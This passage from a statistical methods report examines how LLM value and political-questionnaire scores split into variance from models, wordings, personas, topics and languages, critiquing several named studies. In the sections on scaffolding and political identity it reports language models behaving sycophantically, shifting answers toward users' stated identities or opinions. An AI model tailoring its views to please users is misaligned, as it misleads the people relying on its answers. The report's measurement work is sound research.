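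Hierarchical Bayesian methods can partly address these problems. The tester starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing which values of each variance are plausible, and updates it with the data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who present the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* framework, recommend this approach particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The analysis can include a level for the developer, so that it doesn't treat models from the same developer as independent.

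The method then estimates each model's score by *partial pooling*, which takes a weighted average of the model's own average and its group's. Suppose a new model averages 74 on a handful of dilemmas, while its developer's models typically average 64. If the error variance of the 74 equals the true variance among that developer's models, the estimate is halfway between, at 69. More dilemmas would move the estimate towards the model's own average.

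With only three developers, however, the estimated variance between developers will depend heavily on the prior. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used Bayesian models on leaderboards where many combinations of model and scaffold were missing. They point out that priors can produce an estimate for a comparison with little data to support it, but can't connect groups of models that share no test conditions. To compare those groups, the tester has to run the missing tests.

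### What the written situations represent

No list exists of all the conflicts between honesty and kindness that a random sample of dilemmas is supposed to represent, and the researcher probably wrote the dilemmas or had a language model write them. Didenko and colleagues examined four banks of value scenarios that a recent benchmark draws on, and found that all four were only in English and three were entirely machine-generated. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two methods. It used GPT-5 mini to expand existing vignettes to about 200 scenarios for each moral foundation, and people validated the results.

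Human checks can remove implausible cases, but they can't add kinds of cases that the generator never writes. If it writes forty cases about weddings and none about bankruptcy, the checked set will have none about bankruptcy either. Resampling also can't add missing kinds of cases. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) resampled the items of a political questionnaire 10,000 times to see how much the differences between languages depended on the choice of items. It describes the intervals as sensitivity to the questionnaire's composition, which is more accurate than calling them ordinary sampling error.

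The most cautious option is to draw conclusions only about the dilemmas in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as report AI 800-3, sets out this choice. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance over the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

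"Similar" dilemmas still need a definition. Hardy and colleagues treat tasks as a sample of those that the same construction and grading process could produce. For value tests, the universe would be every dilemma that the same instructions, generator and human checks could produce. This universe is narrow, but another tester can repeat the process and check whether the scores hold. Repeating it doesn't show that the dilemmas resemble those that users bring, and Hardy and colleagues note the same limit in their own benchmarks.

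A tester could instead define the universe by content, listing the relationships, stakes and reasons for lying that the conclusion should cover, then commissioning several dilemmas for each combination. For a claim about ordinary use, the best source would be a random sample of real conversations in which people ask for advice. Most testers don't have access to such a sample, and someone would still have to decide which conversations involve a conflict between honesty and kindness.

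Whichever definition the tester chooses, they can treat the writer of the dilemmas as a facet. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) did something close to this with rewritten complaints. It crossed 1,000 complaints with 36 personas, two banks of machine-written rewrites and six orders of the answer options, and counted a persona effect as shared only if it appeared in both banks. Each bank had only one rewrite per persona for each complaint, so the study could not separate the effect of an odd paraphrase from a persona effect specific to that complaint and bank. Two banks are also very few, and agreement between them is weaker evidence of a shared effect if their generators write in similar ways.

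### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

The score equation adds effects without limit. If a model has a universe score of 97 and a situation adds 8 points, the predicted score is 105, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The problem is worst for forced choices, where each answer scores either 0 or 100.

A *logistic mixed model* applies the same sum of effects to the log-odds of an answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing the truth to the chance of not choosing it. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. If a wording adds 1 to the log-odds in two dilemmas, a 50 per cent chance of choosing the truth rises to 73 per cent, while a 95 per cent chance rises only to 98. In an analysis of ordinary scores, the gains of 23 and 3 points look like an interaction between wording and situation, even though the wording has the same effect on the log-odds in both dilemmas.

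Hardy and colleagues chose this kind of statistical model because ordinary methods are particularly misleading when scores are near the floor or ceiling. NIST recommends the same family of models and gives an example of the information they add to an average. A set of AI models scored about 83 per cent on both a simple table task and a logical fallacy task. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table task than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more from question to question.

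Variance shares on the log-odds scale are not directly comparable with an eta squared calculated from raw ratings, because they describe the variance in an unobserved tendency. The standard logistic model fixes the leftover variance on this scale at π²/3, or about 3.29. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, the variance between models was 1.86 for one type of hallucination, so the models' share was 1.86/(1.86 + 3.29), or 36 per cent.

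Questionnaires raise a different problem, because their answers are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be larger than the step from "neutral" to "agree". An *ordinal mixed model* again assumes an underlying tendency, and estimates the cut points on it where one answer changes to the next (four on a five-point scale). According to the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, treating the answers as plain numbers is usually defensible if there are at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. Kishore advises checking the results against an ordinal model when the scale is short and many scores are at either end.

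Neither statistical model helps much if the answers barely vary. Sühr and colleagues could not carry out a factor analysis of answers given without personas, because the answers varied too little even at higher temperatures. If every AI model in a value test always recommends telling the truth, the estimated variance between models is zero. The test then can't rank the models because they all agree, and that agreement may be the most important result. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) warns that low variance can also make a trivial difference look statistically impressive.

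The tester can write harder dilemmas, which is the right choice for ranking models. But keeping only the dilemmas on which models disagree changes the universe of dilemmas and raises the models' share of the variance, just as extreme personas raised theirs.

Setting the temperature to zero can make matters worse by turning variance between runs into variance between wordings, which extra runs can't average away. Suppose a model chooses the truthful answer 60 per cent of the time under one wording and 40 per cent under another. At ordinary temperature, the variance between wordings is 100 squared percentage points and the variance between runs is 2,400. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the scores become 100 and 0. The run variance disappears and the wording variance rises to 2,500, the same total as before.

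Didenko and colleagues quote Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only move variance in this way, or may bias the score. For example, if the two wordings gave 60 and 70 per cent, both would become 100 at temperature zero. The average would jump from 65 to 100, and the sensitivity to wording would seem to disappear. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. A tester who cares about ordinary use should keep the temperature that users get and do several runs.

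### When an interaction may itself be a value

The formulas treat the model-by-situation interaction (ms) as noise and include it in the relative error variance. But some of that interaction may reflect differences in the models' values. For example, one model may be candid with Maya and gentle with the dying patient, while another does the reverse, because they differ on when honesty matters.

The formula is still right for some claims. A general claim that one model is more honest than another requires a difference that holds across situations. Also, some interactions between model and situation have nothing to do with values. A model may react to an incidental word in the nurse's dilemma, or may have seen a similar story in training, and these effects can recur on every run.

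Hardy and colleagues examined the effect of this choice on nine benchmarks of AI agents. They used the same data to rank complete systems of model and scaffold, and then the underlying models. An advantage that a model has only with one scaffold counts as a real difference when ranking systems, but as error when ranking models. The coefficients were 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

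A large interaction doesn't necessarily reflect a model's values, however. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same items. These shifts matter to a company that uses the scaffold, but the models may have been reacting to a change of format, because the scaffold also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the requests it passed on.

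A tester can separate the two readings by making the *type* of situation a fixed facet, with several random situations nested within each type. If a model is more candid in families than at work, the difference should reappear in new family and work dilemmas, whereas a reaction to one stray word should not. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used this design for examinations, with random tasks nested within two fixed types of writing task. It estimated the variance components separately for each type and the covariances between types, which show whether people who do well on one type also do well on the other.

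In the invented example, V(ms) is 12. Suppose that half the dilemmas are about family and half about work, that 4 of the 12 comes from models favouring honesty more in one type than in the other, and that the remaining 8 comes from particular dilemmas within a type. A model's universe score for family honesty includes its general tendency and its family adjustment, so the variance between models is 4 + 4, or 8. The relative error variance for one rating falls from 24 to 20. The coefficient for ranking models on family honesty is therefore 8/28, or 0.29, compared with 0.14 for honesty in general.

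The same figures imply that family honesty and work honesty are uncorrelated across models. The general tendency moves both scores in the same direction, and the adjustment moves them in opposite directions. Because the two have equal variances, their contributions to the covariance cancel. A tester could still average the two scores, but the average would not show which model to trust at work.

The tester should choose the types of dilemma before seeing the results, since almost any set of dilemmas can be sorted afterwards into groups on which the models seem to differ. Each type also needs enough dilemmas. Splitting twenty dilemmas into ten types would leave two per type, and a model's reaction to a stray word in one of them could again be mistaken for a value.

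## Questionnaire studies with reworded prompts and assigned personas

Two studies from 2026 gave political questionnaires to language models and divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between models accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variance on the main axes in one study, but less than 3 per cent of the variance in the other, even though the models leaned in much the same direction in both. The studies varied different conditions around the questions, so their percentages do not measure the same thing.

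### Rewording the request

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used three political questionnaires that anyone can take online. The Political Compass has 62 statements and places people on an economic and a social axis. SapplyValues has 46 statements and three axes, and 8Values has 70 statements and four axes. The model rates its agreement with each statement, and the questionnaire's website converts the full set of answers into a position on each axis.

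First, 26 models completed each questionnaire ten times with an identical prompt. On the Political Compass, 25 of them scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. Model identity explained 88% to 96% of the variance in scores (eta squared), depending on the axis, and variation between runs explained the rest.

The team then tested the effect of prompt wording on seven models, most of them not among the 26. They put one of ten prefixes before every statement, such as "State your opinion on the following proposition" or "How do you feel about the following proposition", and each model completed each questionnaire once per prefix. On the five axes in the main results, eta squared was 0.90 to 0.98 for model identity and less than 0.02 for wording. An appendix gives somewhat different figures for all nine axes. There, eta squared for model identity was 0.96 to 0.99 on eight axes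 and 0.73 on the authority axis of SapplyValues.

Even the small share for wording is mostly chance. The averages for the ten prefixes would differ a little even if the prefixes had no effect. With seven models and ten prefixes, chance alone would give wording about one seventh of the variance that differences between models don't explain. On the progressive axis of SapplyValues, differences between models leave 9.9 per cent of the variance unexplained, so chance would give wording about 1.4 per cent, and the observed share is 1.7 per cent. On the social axis of the Political Compass, chance would give 0.7 per cent, and the observed share is 0.6 per cent.

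Because each model used each prefix only once, the study can't separate chance from prefixes that affect some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash allows a rough check because it was tested in both halves of the study. Its economic score on the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, had a standard deviation of 0.72 over ten identical runs and only 0.23 over the ten prefixes. If the prefixes had affected this model much, the second figure should have been larger.

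This tested only small changes in wording, though. The ten prefixes are near-identical paraphrases, which Kishore warns will hide wording variance, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the statements and answer codes. Sakhawat and colleagues deliberately left the statements unchanged because a reworded item would need fresh evidence that it still measures the same thing. They took the prefixes from a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, which had found that paraphrases and restrictions on the answer could shift a model's Political Compass score. The new result shows that a tester can safely swap one polite lead-in for another, but not that they could rewrite the statements or change the answer format.

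A high share for model identity is also a poor measure of how far apart the models are. In the seven-model data, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 3.0 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, and the other six scored between −6.3 and −2.5. The published averages and standard deviations imply that removing Grok would reduce the variance between models from 8.4 to 1.5. But the models' share would fall only from 99 to 97 per cent, because the scores barely vary from one prefix to another.

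The choice of questionnaire matters far more than the choice of prefix. Across models, scores on the three economic axes correlate at 0.91 to 0.92, so the models rank in nearly the same order on all three. The social axis of the Political Compass and the authority axis of SapplyValues correlate at only 0.03, although both run from liberty to authority. The two questionnaires would therefore give unrelated rankings of models on authority, even if each ranking were stable across prefixes.

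### Assigning political personas

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, instead kept the wording fixed and changed the persona the model had to play. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered 70 statements in the style of 8Values. Each model answered the full set ten times without a persona and ten times under each of 12 political personas, for a total of 63,700 answers.

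Each persona was a text of 70 to 250 words in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The personas pushed towards the economic left, the economic right, libertarianism or authoritarianism, each at three strengths. The strongest left-wing persona, for example, treated all wealth as theft.

Bućan and colleagues call this treatment contextual framing, but it is a persona in the terms used here. It accounts for 88 per cent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 per cent on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. Model identity accounts for 2.5 and 0.7 per cent, respectively. The strongest authoritarian persona cut the models' average liberty score from about 56 to about 6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

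To check whether a long system prompt could move the answers regardless of its content, the team wrote a politically neutral persona about as long as the strongest political ones. It moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1's scores by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 points for the four strongest political personas. The larger shifts therefore came mostly from the political content, at least in this model, the only one given the neutral persona.

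The interaction between model and persona accounts for a further 8 per cent of the variance on the economic axis and 5 per cent on the society axis, three to seven times as much as model identity alone. Personas shift some models further than others, by an average of 33 points for Kimi K2 and 24 for DeepSeek. Five of the seven models also gave less left-wing answers on the economic axis under the strongest left-wing persona than under the middle one.

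The size of a shift also depends on where the model starts. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had further to move under a right-wing persona. The strongest right-wing persona moved the models by 52 points on average, and the strongest left-wing one by 38. The models ended up 11 points from the right-wing extreme under the first and 8 points from the left-wing extreme under the second. Bućan and colleagues conclude that the models moved further to the right because of where they started, not because they adopt right-wing personas more readily.

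### Why the headlines are opposite

Bućan and colleagues give most of the explanation themselves: Sakhawat and colleagues varied the wording without changing the persona, and they did the opposite.

| | Sakhawat and colleagues | Bućan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions around the questions | Ten near-identical prefixes | No persona and 12 political personas |
| Models in this analysis | 7 | 7 |
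| Share for model identity | 90 to 98% | Under 3% |
| Share for the conditions | Under 2% | 88 to 93% |
| Question it answers | If a tester words the lead-in differently, will the models keep their positions? | If a developer assigns a political persona, how much does it matter which model plays it? |

A variance share depends on the levels that the tester picks. One study used prefixes that should not change the answers, while the other used personas written to change them. If the personas had moved scores only a tenth as far, their variance would have been a hundredth as large. On the economic axis, with everything else unchanged, model identity would then have accounted for about 56 per cent of the variance and personas for 20 per cent.

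Bućan and colleagues concede that the personas' share is high "partly by construction", but they argue that the low share for models is a real finding. If one model had not adopted the personas, its scores would have stayed the same while the other models' scores changed, and the models' share would have been higher. This is a fair argument about compliance, since all seven models adopted the personas, but the low share is weaker evidence about the models' own leanings. It is calculated from each model's average over 13 conditions, and in 12 of them the prompt assigns the model a persona's beliefs.

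The two studies agree where they measured the same thing. Without a persona, all seven models in the second study scored on the progressive side and six scored on the economic left, much like 25 of the 26 models in the first. Grok was the exception on economics in both seven-model samples.

The first study is the better guide to how a model answers without an assigned persona, and the second to how it answers when a company's system prompt gives it a political one. Neither study used personas in the proportions that real users and developers do, so their results don't measure how much personas matter in ordinary use. The studies also didn't cross personas with wordings, so they don't show whether a reworded description of the same persona would produce the same shift.

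### What a whole-test score hides

Both teams analysed whole-test scores, which average over dozens of statements. Averaging alone can raise the models' share of the variance. In the invented honesty example, models account for 4 of the 50 units of variance in single ratings, or 8 per cent. Suppose the tester averages each model's ratings over the same 60 dilemmas, separately for each wording, and analyses only the averages. The 20 units of variance between dilemmas disappear, because every average contains the same dilemmas. The variance from effects tied to particular dilemmas shrinks to a sixtieth. This leaves about 4.2 units for models, 1.0 for wordings and 2.2 for everything else, so the models' share rises to 57 per cent.

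The share for wording also rises, from 2 to 14 per cent, because a wording that raises every answer also raises the average. Averaging therefore can't explain why the ten prefixes had so little effect on the political scores. But it could hide the effect of a prefix that pushed some answers up and others down by the same amount.

It also hides how a model arrived at its score. Two models could both score near the middle of an axis, one by choosing neutral answers and the other by giving strong answers that cancel out. In the data of Bućan and colleagues, Qwen3.6 Max Preview without a persona chose the neutral option for 82 per cent of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so for 6 per cent. These rates were largely unrelated to the models' political positions.

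Bućan and colleagues found that a persona tends to shift answers to the same statements in every model. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, the shifts on the 70 statements had an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models, and answers to about three quarters of the statements moved in the same direction in all seven models. Under the mildest, the correlation was 0.46. Much of the variation between statements in how far a persona shifts the answers is therefore common to all the models, and this shared variation wouldn't affect their ranking.

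Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* what happens to the shares of variance when each answer counts separately. They wrote 450 dilemmas about US policy and turned each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. The model commented on each item in up to 200 words, and three AI judges placed the comment on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). The system prompt could give the model a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The user could also reveal a political identity, an opinion, both or neither.

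Five models completed the full design, and the team ran a separate analysis of variance for each:

| Source | Share of variance, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Persona assigned to the model | 11 to 25% |
| User's political identity | 4 to 15% |
| User's stated opinion | 5 to 7% |
| Any single interaction among these | 4% at most |
| Left over | 58 to 66% |

The political personas here account for at most a quarter of the variance, compared with about nine tenths in the study by Bućan and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from the unit of analysis. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the persona accounts for 24.9 per cent of the variance and all the experimental factors together for 38.9 per cent. Averaging over the 450 dilemmas first would have raised the persona's share to 24.9/38.9, or 64 per cent. For the other four models, the same calculation gives 29 to 59 per cent. The personas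 were also milder, since they described groups of voters instead of stating a set of beliefs, and the prompts included competing cues from the user.

Fu and colleagues describe the leftover 58 to 66 per cent of variance as item-level, but this is only partly justified because their analysis doesn't include the dilemma as a factor. Some dilemmas probably draw more right-wing comments under every condition, which doesn't affect comparisons between personas. A persona may also matter more for some topics, such as military force, than for others, such as internet access, and that would affect any conclusion about personas in general. The leftover variance also includes the judges' errors. Since every dilemma appears under every condition, the team could add the dilemma to the analysis to separate the consistent differences between dilemmas from the other two sources.

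The study analyzed each model separately, so these figures don't measure the share of variance due to model identity. A simpler part of the study compared 13 models without personas, and their ranking depended heavily on the type of cue. The team measured the gap between the pull of right-wing and left-wing cues on each model. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points when users revealed only an identity and −5.2 when they stated only an opinion, meaning it moved away from the stated view. Llama 3.3 70B had gaps of 4.6 and 10.3.

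Across all 13 models, the two gaps had a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi would look resistant in a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions but the most pliable of all the models in one that used only identities, and an average of the two scores would describe neither behaviour.

### Separating runs from personas

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) kept individual questions in the analysis and measured two kinds of spread. It used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Fifteen models rated every question from 0 to 5, ten times under each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1.

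The spread across runs is the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each pairing of persona and question, averaged over all 3,000 pairings. Moral robustness is defined as the reciprocal of this average, so a model with half the spread is twice as robust.

To measure the spread across personas, they first averaged each persona's ten runs on each question, which removes most of the chance variation. They then took the standard deviation of the 100 persona averages for each question and averaged it over the 30 questions to get the model's moral susceptibility. Neither measure includes differences between questions, because both compare ratings of the same question.

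Robustness varied 33-fold, from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Susceptibility varied only 1.6-fold, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03. A tester who gets the same rating all ten times they repeat a prompt has therefore learned almost nothing about how easily a persona would change that rating.

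The 33-fold difference looks smaller in rating points. The average standard deviation across runs was 0.009 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 for DeepSeek V3, on a scale with a range of 5 points. Even for DeepSeek V3, the ratings varied more than twice as much across personas as across runs.

The ratio also depends on the temperature. Suppose one model prefers a rating of 4 to a rating of 3 by odds of 2 to 1, and another prefers it by only 1.1 to 1. At a temperature of 1, their standard deviations are nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.50. A temperature of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, to about 1,000 to 1 and 2.6 to 1. The standard deviations become 0.03 and 0.45, so a 6 per cent difference has become a 14-fold one. Costa and colleagues report that the gaps in robustness also widen as the temperature falls for the five OpenAI models, for which they could calculate both measures at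 any temperature. The 33-fold difference applies to these models at a temperature of 0.1, and users at ordinary temperatures would probably see a much smaller one.

### Whether training explains the two kinds of spread

Costa and colleagues found that models from the same developer had similar robustness, and that the developer accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in log robustness. They suggest that robustness comes from post-training, in which a developer uses feedback and examples to shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. Susceptibility differed little between models, and its differences between developers were not statistically significant. They attribute susceptibility to pre-training, the earlier stage, because developers use much of the same text for it.

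The claim about robustness is plausible, but comparing developers can't establish it. Models from one developer usually share more than their post-training, including pre-training data, architecture and the software that runs them. Any of these could make their answers steadier at a given temperature.

The claim about susceptibility has less support. Developer accounts for 54% of the variance in susceptibility (eta squared = 0.54), which is not obviously small. With 15 models from six developers, chance alone would produce an eta squared of about 0.36 on average, and a standard correction for this lowers the estimate to about 0.28. Five of the six developers contributed only two models, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Even if all models were similarly susceptible, that would not point to pre-training in particular, because developers also use similar post-training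 methods and every model in this study played the same 100 characters on the same short scale.

A direct test would compare each model before and after post-training, under the same personas. Costa and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but one of their methods would also suit models without post-training, which often ignore instructions about the answer format. For some models, they avoided relying on a formatted answer by reading the probability of each rating directly instead of sampling answers.

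Sakhawat and colleagues made a similar comparison with two Llama 3 models, using each model's most probable answer to each statement before and after post-training. On the economic axis of 8Values, where a higher score means more support for equality, the smaller model's score rose from 41 to 62 and the larger model's from 51 to 66. Post-training can evidently change a model's political position substantially. The comparison used one answer per statement and no personas, so it doesn't show how post-training affects either kind of spread.

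### Values that personas barely move

Personas affect some values more than others. Lee, Lee and Cho (2026), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models hundreds of random demographic personas, each with an age, sex, income, religion, occupation and country. The paper appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but its first version and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024.

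On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, about 90 per cent of the answers on harm and fairness fell on two neighbouring points of a six-point scale. For loyalty, authority and purity, the figure was 62 to 68 per cent. Lee and colleagues also found that adding personas changed the distribution of answers less for harm and fairness than for the other three concerns. The same division appeared in all seven models.

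In a second questionnaire, average agreement with tradition on a six-point scale was 2.5 for non-religious personas and 4.3 for Orthodox Christian ones. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare, and the persona's sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues caution that the models may be repeating stereotypes about religious people instead of representing them accurately.

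The newer models in the study by Costa and colleagues follow a similar pattern. Averaged over the 15 models, the spread across personas was 0.55 points for fairness and 0.63 for harm, compared with 0.91 for the other three concerns. Fairness scores varied less than the model's overall average in all 15 models, and harm scores in 13. These personas came from a different collection and were not demographic profiles drawn at random, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to one set of personas.

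Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training that emphasises safety and fairness, but the scale's upper limit could explain part of it. Without personas, the models in the later study rated harm at 4.1 and fairness at 4.4 out of 5 on average, so no persona could raise fairness by more than 0.6 points. The averages for loyalty, authority and purity were between 1.9 and 2.6, which left room to move in either direction.

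The choice of personas also matters. A farm manager in Italy and a retired clerk in Peru presumably both object to cruelty, so a model that plays them well should give similar answers about harm. One of the 100 personas used by Costa and colleagues lowered the average rating for harm from 4.1 to 2.9. This suggests that the right persona will change the models' answers about harm, but that random demographic profiles rarely produce one. Lee and colleagues did not test personas or prompts written to overcome the models' resistance.

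They also drew three separate sets of 200 personas and found that the average answers correlated at about 0.99 between sets. This is weak evidence for their claim that the pattern lies in the models and not in the personas, because averages over 200 random draws would match closely even if every persona had a strong effect. Two random samples of 200 people would also give very similar average answers, even if the people in them disagreed with each other. The concentration of answers within each set is much better evidence for the claim.

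### Five versions of a two-way choice

For the last of these studies, *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), Seulki Lee collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models. Roughly a third were about values, and the rest were about which evidence and sources to trust. Each values question set two of ten values against each other, such as security and universalism. Lee combined the 45 possible pairs with seven professional fields, three levels of severity and three deadlines, which gives 2,835 conditions. Lee gave each model five variants of every condition at a temperature of zero, but did not test different wordings or personas.

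Lee then checked the consistency of the choices in four of the seven fields. Depending on the model, all five variants produced the same choice in 57 to 69 per cent of conditions. At least three of the five agreed in every condition for every model. Lee takes this to confirm that the models have "genuine, measurable preferences".

The 100 per cent figure is uninformative because, with five answers and only two options, one option must receive at least three. Answers chosen by coin flip would also have scored 100 per cent. The score could fall short only if an answer were missing, since four answers can split evenly.

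If a model chose at random between two options, its choices on all five variants would match only one time in 16, or about 6 per cent, so the models were far from choosing at random. But two different patterns could produce full agreement in, say, 59 per cent of conditions. A model might have a 90 per cent chance of making its usual choice on each variant of every condition. Or it might make the same choice on every variant in 56 per cent of conditions and choose at random in the others.

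Lee could tell these patterns apart by reporting how the answers split in the conditions without full agreement. In the first case, about four fifths of those conditions would split four to one. In the second, only a third would, and the rest would split three to two. The difference matters to anyone deciding where to use a model, because the second pattern would mean some kinds of dilemma have no settled answer.

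To check how much of the disagreement was chance, Lee repeated some of the prompts exactly and got the same choice 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from the variants. However, this compares how often two answers agree with how often five agree, which exaggerates the gap. If the models were equally unstable on every prompt, five exact repeats would all agree about 80 to 97 per cent of the time. That is still well above the 57 to 69 per cent for the five variants, so the conclusion still holds.

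The timing of the repeats is less clear, because Lee gives an interval of three to four weeks but first used two of the models on 9 and 10 April and dates the results to 10 April at the latest.

The overall agreement also depends on which values Lee paired. Choices between hedonism and universalism were almost perfectly consistent, while choices between neighbouring values such as security and universalism were among the least consistent, so the easy pairs raise the average. The paper's headline result, that four of the models rank universalism first and four rank security first, depends on the hard choice between security and universalism. The split also varies by field. In dilemmas about defence, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 switch from universalism to security, leaving two models that favour universalism and six that favour security.

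Lee's "framing sensitivity" is mostly variation between situations. The prompt gave only the two values and the conditions, so the model had to invent a dilemma to fit them before choosing. Two variants could therefore involve different people, stakes and reasons for choosing either side. A model that chooses security in one story and universalism in another may be responding sensibly to the details.

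Because each model answers only the dilemmas it wrote, situations are nested within models, and a model that writes easy dilemmas for itself will look more consistent than one that writes hard ones. Lee acknowledges that a model may write stories that favour its usual choice, and proposes adding some dilemmas that are identical for all models. The existing stories could serve the same purpose if every model also answered the others' dilemmas. The tester could then separate the effect of the model that wrote the story from the effect of the model that made the choice.

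## Free-text experiments that cross language, topic and model

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from nine developers write short passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. Every model wrote on every topic in every language, so the team could estimate the contribution of language, topic, model and all their interactions from one data set.

### How each cell gets its own scale

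A cell in this study is one model writing on one topic in one language. In each of the 2,464 cells, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request, for a total of about 74,000 passages. For example, one prompt asks for a news article about climate change, focusing on mitigation and "supporting" environmental policies. A neutral prompt replaces "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

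Software then converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A logistic regression, which the team calls a probe, learns from the 20 one-sided passages in a cell to distinguish the case for from the case against. For each neutral passage, the probe gives a probability, p, that the passage belongs with the case for, and the score is 2p − 1. A passage that resembles both sides equally scores 0, and one with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.6. The team repeated this with three embedding models, standardised the scores and averaged them. A cell's *neutral point* is the average score of its ten neutral passages.

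Each cell, or combination of model, topic and language, has its own scale. For example, the probe for Greek passages on immigration by one model uses only that model's Greek text on that topic. Researchers therefore don't have to decide where the political centre lies in Greece or compare Greek sentences directly with English ones.

A drawback of this scale is that it removes any slant that runs through everything a model writes. If a model's arguments for immigration, its arguments against it and its neutral passages all moved to the right by the same amount, the neutral score would not change. The score shows where a model's neutral writing falls between its own arguments for and against, so it doesn't measure where the model stands politically.

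### The variance components

Amayuelas and colleagues treated models, languages and topics as random and estimated the components from expected mean squares:

| Source | Share of total variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within cells | 88.02% | 84.9 to 90.5 |
| Language | 1.01% | 0.2 to 2.3 |
| Language × topic | 6.42% | 5.1 to 7.8 |
| Topic | 3.13% | 0.8 to 6.1 |
| Model | 0.04% | 0.0 to 0.2 |
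| Model × language | 0.26% | 0.0 to 0.5 |
| Model × topic | 0.06% | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Model × language × topic | 1.07% | 0.5 to 1.6 |

The paper's headline result is that language explains about five times as much variance as the choice of model. This comparison leaves out the first row and uses only the other 12 per cent of the variance. Language and its interaction with topic make up 62 per cent of that remainder, topic 26 per cent, and the four terms that involve the model 12 per cent. Of all the variance between single passages, the language terms account for 7.4 per cent and the model terms for 1.4 per cent.

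The two language terms matter when a tester measures the neutral point in English and assumes it holds for users in Thailand. They don't affect a comparison of models in the same language.

The model component of 0.04 per cent is much smaller than the 90 per cent or more that Sakhawat and colleagues found on their main questionnaire axes. They used whole-test scores on a fixed political scale, which preserves a model's general slant. Here, the neutral point removes much of that slant before the analysis begins, so the small component doesn't show that the 11 models have the same politics.

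Model identity plays a larger role in a different score from the same project. The team also had an AI judge compare matched passages for and against each position, to see whether the model had helped both sides equally. The share of even-handed pairs ranged from 69 per cent for Aya Expanse 32B to nearly 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The models still had their lowest rates on the same three topics: gender, immigration and climate change. The imbalances the judge found favoured the case for the position 11.5 times as often as the case against it.

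### What varies within a cell

The 88 per cent covers more than the effect of paraphrasing, because the ten neutral prompts in a cell also differ in content and genre. Each prompt combines one of five aspects of the topic, one of five sentence frames and one of five stance words, and the team drew ten of the 125 possible combinations. One climate prompt might ask for a news article about mitigation and another for a report on the economy. In this report's terms, the aspect changes the situation, the frame changes the genre and therefore the framing, and only the stance word changes just the wording.

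These named features explain little of the within-cell variance by themselves. Aspect accounts for 3.8 per cent, stance word for 1.1 per cent and frame for 1.0 per cent. The particular combination matters much more, and the average effect of a specific prompt across all the models accounts for up to 45 per cent.

Randomness in sampling also contributes to the spread. When Amayuelas and colleagues regenerated the neutral passages of five models at temperature zero, the within-cell share was 86.8 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent at the usual temperature of 0.7. They conclude that the spread comes from the prompts and not from sampling. The two shares alone can't establish this, because temperature zero may only have moved variance from runs to prompts.

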